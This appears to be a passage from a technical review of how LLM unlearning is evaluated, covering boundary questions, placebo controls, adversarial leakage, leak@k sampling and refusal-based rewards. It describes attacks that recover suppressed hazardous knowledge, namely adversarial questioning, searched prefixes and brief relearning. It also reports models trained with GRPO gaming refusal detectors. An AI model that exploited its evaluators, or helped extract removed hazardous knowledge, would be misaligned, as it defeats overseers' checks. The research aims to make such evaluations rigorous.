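In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used questions much closer to the target. They had GPT-5.2 find 25 categories in each of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections, then write four harmless questions for each category in the style of the originals. They call these 100 questions per subject *boundary questions*. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning for three of their models. ELM, one of the unlearning methods, trains the model to write about the target topic as a novice would.

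| Model, method and subject | All of MMLU | MMLU questions on the subject | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 59% → 58% | 72% → 69% | 98% → 47% |
| Llama 3, ELM, cybersecurity | 60% → 54% | 56% → 52% | 97% → 38% |
| Llama 3, RMU, biology | 60% → 40% | 75% → 38% | 100% → 26% |

Zephyr's loss on boundary questions barely shows in its MMLU score, even on the biology questions alone. In Llama 3 with RMU, the damage is so broad that any of the three tests would have revealed it.

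One hundred questions are enough to detect a 50-point fall, which is about ten standard errors. The quality of the questions is less certain. An expert checked only the cybersecurity questions, and the original models got 96 to 100 percent right, which is surprising for questions meant to require expert knowledge. Diamant and colleagues also tuned the methods they ran themselves to lower the WMDP score while preserving MMLU, so the tuning did not aim to preserve accuracy on the boundary questions.

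Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replaced the choice between near and distant questions with a curve. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. A language model then wrote five questions about each article. For every distance x from the target,

ripple(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x.

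When damage is plotted against distance from the target, selective unlearning should give a curve that starts high and soon falls to about zero, while general damage gives one that stays high. All eight methods that Rinberg and colleagues tested on Llama 3 did the most damage near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the distance grew, but with GradDiff and one other method, accuracy stayed low at every distance. ELM's curve was nearly the same on four model families, so the shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

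Rinberg and colleagues also found that performance fell much less on even the nearest topics than on WMDP questions, which seems to conflict with the collapse on boundary questions. The style of the questions may explain the difference. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 imitate WMDP's wording and format, whereas Rinberg and colleagues drew their questions from Wikipedia facts. If unlearning affects how a model responds to WMDP's style as well as its subject matter, performance will fall more on imitations of WMDP than on other questions about equally close topics.

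Part of the conflict may come from the order of the answer options. In Rinberg and colleagues' questions, the right answer is C 44 percent of the time and A only 10 percent. A damaged model may give the same letter for every question, so it would score 44 percent if it always chose C but 10 percent if it always chose A. This could affect a before-after difference, although Rinberg and colleagues say the imbalance does not, because both models answer the same questions. Shuffling the options would remove the problem.

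### Shared words and shared forms

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, separated closeness of subject from closeness of wording. One of their targets was the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, in which a space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They tested four kinds of question about things the model should keep:

- general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination;
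- questions in the same form as a forget-set question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres;
- questions that share a word with the target, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific;
- other facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight.

The table gives the percentage of questions that a small Llama model answered correctly after training on a simpler dataset. This dataset contained only direct questions about the disaster and questions about related topics that the model was supposed to remember.

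| | General knowledge | Same form | Shared word | Closest facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |

NPO and RMU look almost perfectly selective when judged by general knowledge, but RMU's model could no longer answer any of the questions about the shuttle. It also reacted to the word "Challenger" only when it was capitalized. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, while RMU's model produced a string of repeated words.

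Better training data was part of the remedy. Peleg and colleagues added questions of all four kinds to the retain set and tested on different questions. GradDiff's average score on everything the model was meant to keep rose from 24 to 45 percent, compared with 51 percent for the original model. GradDiff also removed knowledge of the disaster more thoroughly. NPO's average score hardly changed.

They then made the model unlearn four topics in turn. With all five methods, MMLU stayed within a point of its original 58 percent, but the score on the facts closest to those topics fell from 44 percent to between 17 and 39 percent. Their own method, JensUn++, did best, losing about 5 points, while GradDiff lost 27. The reported scores fit a test of 75 questions, in which case JensUn++ lost only four questions. That could easily be chance, but GradDiff's loss is too large to explain that way.

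Tests on close neighbours often use too small a sample. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) checks how many of 20 questions from the same dataset keep their answers after unlearning, so each changed answer moves the score by 5 percentage points. The paper averages the results over many unlearning runs, which makes the overall figure steadier, but the score for any one model is still imprecise.

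### Questions that mix both sets

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, gave an early warning about testing questions on the target separately from questions on everything else. Of 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models, 82 percent tested this way. A method can do well on such a test by sorting questions into the two types, without removing anything selectively.

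One test used prompts that joined two TOFU questions, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. The reference model, retrained without the forget set, behaved as intended: it invented an answer about the author it had never seen and named the other correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about the forget set refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forget-set questions and corrupts them before they reach the model, sometimes left the whole prompt uncorrupted, and the model revealed the name it should have hidden. Gradient ascent was more stable on the paired questions, but its score on the retain set was lower to begin with.

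They also replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in WMDP's biology material. The right answer was still there, so a model that had kept its knowledge should have had little trouble. Accuracy fell by 12 percent for the original model and by 27 percent after RMU. On college biology, the falls were 2 and 20 percent. Without the original model's results on the altered questions, the whole 27 percent would have looked like an effect of unlearning. *BLUR* (2025) later built a benchmark around combined questions of this kind, including ones for the Harry Potter model.

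### Placebo controls

A control run, like a placebo in a drug trial, changes the model in the same way as the unlearning run but does not target the forget set. If performance on the forget set drops as much in the control run as in the unlearning run, there is no evidence that the method is selective, however low the forget score.

One control applies the same unlearning method, with the same settings and number of steps, to unrelated data. The other changes the weights at random by the same total amount. If the real update has length L (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and the model has n weights, noise with a standard deviation of L/√n on each weight has about the same length.

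Nobody appears to have published either control in full for a language model, but several experiments come close. Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a request in which half of the facts were new to the model. After 12 steps, the probability of the right answer had fallen by 0.012 on the learned facts in the request and by 0.014 on the retain set, so the drop was not yet selective. When the request contained only learned facts, the probability had fallen by 0.074 on those facts and by 0.004 on the retain set after the same number of steps. A full placebo would have used only facts the model had never learned, and then tested the facts that the real run targeted.

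A placebo that unlearns unfamiliar facts would probably be too harsh, because it does more general damage than the real request would. Using facts that the model has learned and is supposed to keep would be fairer. On TOFU, a tester could unlearn one group of authors in one copy of the model and another group in a second copy, so that each run serves as the other's placebo. Selectivity would be how much more the loss on each group rises when that group is the target than when the other group is. Because both runs would be tested on the same questions, damage to fragile facts could not be mistaken for successful unlearning.

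Gulati and Wunder's routine update is a placebo that controls for ordinary training but not for an unlearning method. It produces a shift of 0.132 on the ArxivMIA forget set, about a quarter of the 0.50 they require.

Random forget sets are another partial control. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves that a retrained model is unlikely to be much more or less accurate on a randomly sampled forget set than on the test set. The paper argues that a good method should do no harm even on such a set. A large fall in accuracy on a random forget set points to general damage.

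The closest experiment on random weight changes used image classifiers. Alkhatib and colleagues added random noise to every weight of five models, increasing it until accuracy fell by at least ten points. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 81 to 32 percent, while it took 20 times as much noise to lower EfficientNet-B0's from 78 to 20 percent. A fixed amount of noise therefore doesn't work as a placebo, and the tester has to match the noise to the update on the same model. Alkhatib and colleagues had a different purpose and did not do this, and they used only one seed.

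*LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) includes a baseline that trains randomly selected weights on the forget set, so it tests the choice of weights rather than the choice of target. The paper also reports that adding noise improves forgetting. In one comparison, noise on all weights lowered the overlap with forget-set answers from 0.084 to 0.072. The difference is small, but noise carries no information about the forget set, so a score that improves with noise at least partly measures general damage.

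Running the same unlearning method on unrelated data is a more informative placebo than adding random noise to the weights. A random change spreads over millions of directions, most of which hardly affect the model's answers, so it will usually do less harm than an optimised update of the same length. Gradient ascent could therefore easily damage the forget set more than random noise does without being selective. Wu and colleagues recommend matching the number of steps and the computing time in any control, which is easy when only the data differ.

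### When losing neighbours is legitimate

Some developers may object that selective deletion is the wrong goal, because knowledge is connected. *PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning personal information, calls it fundamentally impossible to forget specific data while preserving related information, because both share the same internal representations. Other results show that damage does spread to related data. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations suffered the most damage. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026), making an image classifier forget tigers cut its accuracy on lions by 75 percent. Similar classes lost a median of 28 percent, and the others 11 percent.

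These experiments show what current methods do, not that targeted forgetting is impossible. A model retrained without the forget set still performs well on the retain set, so at least one set of weights has both properties. A model can also learn to recognise lions without having seen a tiger. *PrivUn* reports that the spread of forgetting does not follow explicit relationships such as social networks, which makes it hard to defend as the removal of connected facts.

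The objection is stronger when someone could use a neighbouring fact to work out the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten they are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur is the father of both. Under the knowledge-level aim, the model must also lose some of these neighbouring facts.

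The method chooses which facts to remove by searching the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. Of the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, it picks the one with the lowest total confidence from the model. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The model is 0.9 confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.95 that she is Ginny's. Breaking both chains requires removing one fact about each parent, so the method picks Arthur as Ginny's father and Molly as Ron's mother, for a total of 1.5. The other two facts should survive. A tester who has this list before unlearning can count the loss of the chosen facts as intended and any other loss as damage. If the search misses a chain, though, the list may be incomplete and the target could still be inferred.

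Under the data-level aim, the retrained reference settles how much loss is legitimate. For any set of neighbouring questions,

excess damage = (loss of the unlearned model) − (loss of the retrained reference).

If the reference has also become worse at those questions, that part of the loss comes from the missing data, not the method. Thaker and colleagues similarly argue that a good deletion should lower scores on retain-set questions whose answers depend on the removed data. A benchmark that treats every such drop as a fault would penalise methods that delete correctly.

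Studies of unlearning hazardous knowledge usually have no retrained model for comparison, and the line between dangerous facts and related harmless ones is partly a matter of policy. A model trained on data without the dangerous documents could serve as a baseline. For example, if it scored 90 percent on Diamant and colleagues' biology questions, most of Zephyr's fall from 98 to 47 percent would be general damage. If it scored 50 percent, nearly all of the fall would match the effect of never having read those documents.

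## Knowledge that is suppressed but not removed

A model can stop answering ordinary questions about the forget set and keep its other abilities while its weights still hold the target knowledge. This is called *suppression*, and the model can still produce the knowledge in response to other questions. The clearest cases come from methods that leave the weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning model instructed to act as if it had never heard of Stephen King. When asked who wrote *The Shining*, the model answers that it has no information about the author, but its hidden reasoning names him.

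Suppression is a real effect of unlearning. A plain question gets less information out of the model than before, so a before-after comparison correctly shows a difference. But suppression is a smaller effect than removal. If a method had removed the knowledge, no test could get more of it out of the unlearned model than out of a model that never had it. To show that knowledge was only suppressed, a tester therefore needs to compare the two models' scores on a test designed to draw out more than a plain question does. Many studies report only the unlearned model's score.

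### High forget quality and high leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU and applied four unlearning methods, including the NPO variants SimNPO and AltPO. A second language model then wrote adversarial questions to draw out the answers despite the unlearning. A third scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

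| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | Forget quality, 400 questions | Leakage, 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

The forget quality test is easy to pass with 40 questions, but the three NPO-type methods did just as well with 400. On plain questions, their truth ratios really were close to those of the retrained reference model.

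Some of the leaks are clearly real. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his writing. A model that had never trained on that sentence would not produce it by chance. It is harder to tell how much knowledge survived, because Gupta and colleagues do not report the leakage rate of a model that never trained on these authors.

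That rate could be high. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his surname. Another answer that counts as a leak is that he is male.

The automatic scoring is also sometimes wrong. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one answer, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and this wrong answer scored 0.739. A correct answer scored 0.190, so no threshold could have sorted both correctly. Of the ten answers, the researcher judged at most five to contain no leak, and the automatic verdict for two of those was "leak". Ten hand-picked answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a model without the knowledge would not score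 zero. The procedure also revised and retried questions that had failed, which gave wrong answers more chances to pass the threshold.

The share of knowledge-based leakage that NPO removed depends on the missing rate. NPO lowered leakage by 14.7 points, which is 17 percent of that leakage if an ignorant model would score zero, 39 percent if it would score 50 percent, and 84 percent if it would score 70 percent. It is also a little unclear which model scored 87.5 percent. Gupta and colleagues attribute the score to the "unprotected base model", which presumably means the fine-tuned model before unlearning, but elsewhere they use "base" for Llama before it trained on TOFU. If they meant that model here, 87.5 percent would be the score of an ignorant model, and we could conclude nothing from the leakage figures.

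Each method's rate comes from 320 answers, eight to each of only 40 questions about two authors. If the model without unlearning also gave 320 answers, RMU's rate is lower than that model's by about ten answers, which could easily be chance. NPO's rate is lower by 4.7 standard errors if all the answers were independent, but by only 1.7 if the eight answers to each question always agreed.

Gupta and colleagues also asked the 40 questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording. They counted an answer as a leak if its word overlap with the correct answer was above 0.3, and only 2.95 percent of answers were leaks. The language and the scoring probably explain this low rate better than the unlearning does. The rates hardly differ between methods, and all four leaked on 10 percent of the German questions and on none of the Arabic, Hindi or Japanese ones. Gupta and colleagues give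 no rate for the model before unlearning. It had learned about the authors in English and may never have been able to answer in Hindi. Word overlap would also miss a correct answer in Arabic script if the reference answer was in English. Successful unlearning across these languages would be surprising, since *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others.

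### Repeated sampling

Most unlearning benchmarks use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. An answer with a probability of 5 percent will then usually never appear. Chatbots in normal use often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who repeats a question gets different answers. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of leaking a fact, the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is

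1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

This assumes that every question has a 5 percent chance of leaking each time the user asks it. If one question in 20 always leaks and the others never do, the average is also 5 percent, but asking repeatedly doesn't increase the share of questions that leak.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measure this growth directly. Their leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. They draw n = 200 answers to each question. When every answer either leaks or does not, and c of them leak, the estimate for that question is

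leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 leaks in 200 answers and k = 20, this gives 0.66. Using all 200 answers makes the estimate steadier than drawing 20 and taking the worst.

The table gives results for TOFU's 400-question forget set. An answer counts as a leak if a separate model judges that it implies the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
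|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. NPO's rise from 21 to 75 percent is not strong support for this, because the retrained reference also rises, from 17 to 62 percent. With 128 attempts, a model can often guess an author's genre or a parent's job.

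Subtracting the reference's score makes the comparison fairer. NPO's excess over the reference is then 0.037 with one answer, or 31 percent of the original model's excess, and 0.123 with 128 answers, or 47 percent. Repeated sampling reveals knowledge that does not appear in a single answer, but much less than one would infer from the raw scores. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the reference at every number of answers, so these averages give no evidence that it fell short of the data-level aim, although individual facts could still leak more often than they should.

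An example from the MUSE news articles shows the same problem. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. The NPO model's greedy answer was about something else, but one of its 64 sampled answers gave 669. One of the retrained reference model's sampled answers also gave 669.

Guessing matters even more on multiple-choice tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues also report leak@k for the option a model picks on WMDP. A model picking at random among four options has a 99 percent chance of choosing the correct one at least once in 16 attempts, so a leak@k curve that rises with k on such a test is no evidence of hidden knowledge.

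RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set, and repeats. Its score after 128 answers is 0.041, far below the reference's 0.622, so the model has learned to avoid correct answers that a model without the knowledge would often guess. That suits the knowledge-level aim, but if a question has only a few plausible answers, someone could find the right one by noticing which answer never appears.

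Sampling settings also affect the result. When sampling was limited to the most likely tokens that together make up 20 percent of the probability, leakage on TOFU hardly grew as more answers were sampled. A tester who samples this narrowly may get a null result that would not hold under looser settings.

### Derived and reworded material

Suppression can also be limited to the material a developer used for unlearning. In the fan-fiction experiment by Jia and colleagues, a membership score suggested less forgetting for sentences further from the novel in the model's internal representation. However, the model had also trained on the fan fiction, and NPO targeted only the novel, so the result is a failure only under the knowledge-level aim.

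Their main experiment used new sentences instead. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and looked for sentences that became more probable, which suggests that those sentences draw on the same knowledge. They rewrote the sentences to be far from the forget set in the model's internal representation, then compared 100 of them with the forget set, using seven measures of unlearning on 18 unlearned models.

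In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1 percent), the two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. In 68 of those 77, the derived sentences appeared less thoroughly unlearned than the forget set. Differences this large occurred in 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 for hazardous biology and 17 for toxic comments.

Jia and colleagues attribute the result to the measures, but acknowledge that the unlearning methods may be responsible. A third possibility is that the scores already differed before unlearning, since the derived sentences had to be fluent and fairly probable under the original model. The experiment compares scores only after unlearning. Comparing how much each set's score changed would separate these explanations.

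Other studies vary the question rather than the text. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 methods on reworded questions and related facts. For example, if the fact to be forgotten was that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, they also asked who William's father is and when Charles's son has his birthday. The methods typically removed only the exact wording. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it doesn't measure the model's free-form answers.

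### Tests that supply the answer

Harder tests can also overstate how much knowledge remains, by teaching the model what it is supposed to have forgotten. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined two common kinds of test. One retrains the model briefly, and the other searches automatically for a text that brings the answers back when placed before each question.

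The searched-for text can be 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can hold up to 100 · log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions take up 1,300 · 2 · 0.55 = 1,430 bits. So the text could in principle contain enough answers to explain the scores of around 55 percent previously reported for such tests on WMDP's biology questions.

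To see whether this could happen, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to search for a text to place before the questions. The text raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. This model had not undergone unlearning, so the rise cannot come from recovering unlearned knowledge.

Feng and colleagues infer that the text carried new information. That is possible, but the search used only seven questions, and a text with room for hundreds of answers does not necessarily contain them. The text may also have helped the model use what it already knew, or pick letters more reliably. In a related test, accuracy was 53.9 percent when the tester took the model's most probable letter, but 26.3 percent when the model had to write the answer out. Because new information or more reliable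 letter choice could raise the score, a higher score under such a test does not by itself show that unlearning had left the knowledge in place.

A tester who retrains an unlearned model on the retain set could mistake better guessing for recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the other authors, who were not in its training data. The authors apparently have enough in common that training on some of them improves a model's guesses about the rest.

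Feng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the recovery can't be explained this way. RMU had reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 percent to 29.9 percent, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4 percent. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to about 400 more questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

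Feng and colleagues recommend limiting and reporting how much information a test can add. A more direct check is to run the same test on a model without the knowledge:

hidden knowledge = (unlearned model's score on the harder test) − (reference's score on the same test).

If the test teaches both models equally well, the effect cancels out. The relearning check by Dorna and colleagues follows this principle.

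### Refusal and evasion counted as forgetting

A model that refuses to answer gets a low forget score whether or not it knows the answer. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) studied this in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning*, using a form of reinforcement learning called *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). Their model writes eight answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

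Researchers tried to make Qwen models forget ten famous people, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Tony Blair, and compared four rewards. The first rewarded answers without forbidden words, such as the person's name. The second did the same but penalised refusals. The third used a language model to reward useful answers about the broader topic that revealed nothing about the person. The fourth rewarded refusals. Most of the successful runs started from a model that already had some training in giving broad answers.

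They then measured the change in forget score on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, and had another language model label answers to 60 new prompts about each person. The table gives medians over the ten people for the models with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Change in forget score | Answers that leak | Answers that refuse or evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | −0.316 | 32.5% | 73.3% |
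| No forbidden words, no refusal | −0.217 | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Useful broad answers | −0.218 | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0% | 100% |

Two rewards lowered the forget score by almost exactly the same amount, but one left 45 percent of answers leaking and the other 1.7 percent. The reward that lowered the forget score most still left about a third of answers leaking. Under the reward that asked for broad answers, 98.3 percent of answers were labelled useful on the broader topic, against 6.7 percent under the refusal reward. The high figure partly reflects what the reward asked for, because an answer can have more than one label and "evade" includes changing the subject.

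The forget score can also change little when a model's behavior changes a lot. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the refusal reward lowered the score by only 0.036, but the median share of answers that leaked on the new prompts was 6.7 percent, down from 100 percent for the original model. The new prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, while the benchmark questions take other forms. The models had probably learned to withhold the information mainly on the kind of prompt used in training.

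Automatic refusal detectors only partly solve the problem, because training can exploit their errors. One model answered a question about Marx with several paragraphs about the rules it had to follow as an AI, which the detector did not count as a refusal. Another, rewarded for refusing, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative," which the detector did count as a refusal.

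Balbastre and colleagues used greedy decoding for the new prompts, so even a leakage rate of zero does not rule out leaks under repeated sampling. They also trained only one model for each person and setting. But the differences in leakage are large, and the original models' rate of about 100 percent shows there was knowledge to suppress.

Refusal may be all that a developer wants from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, so a tester can report refusals separately from accuracy. Suppose an unlearned model refuses 80 of 100 questions and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 15 percent, which looks like forgetting, but its accuracy on the questions it tried to answer is 75 percent. That 75 percent can't be assumed to apply to the 80 refused questions, because the model may have tried only the ones it knew. For the refused questions, the tester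 can compare the probabilities that the unlearned model and a reference model give to the correct answers, since neither model has to reply.
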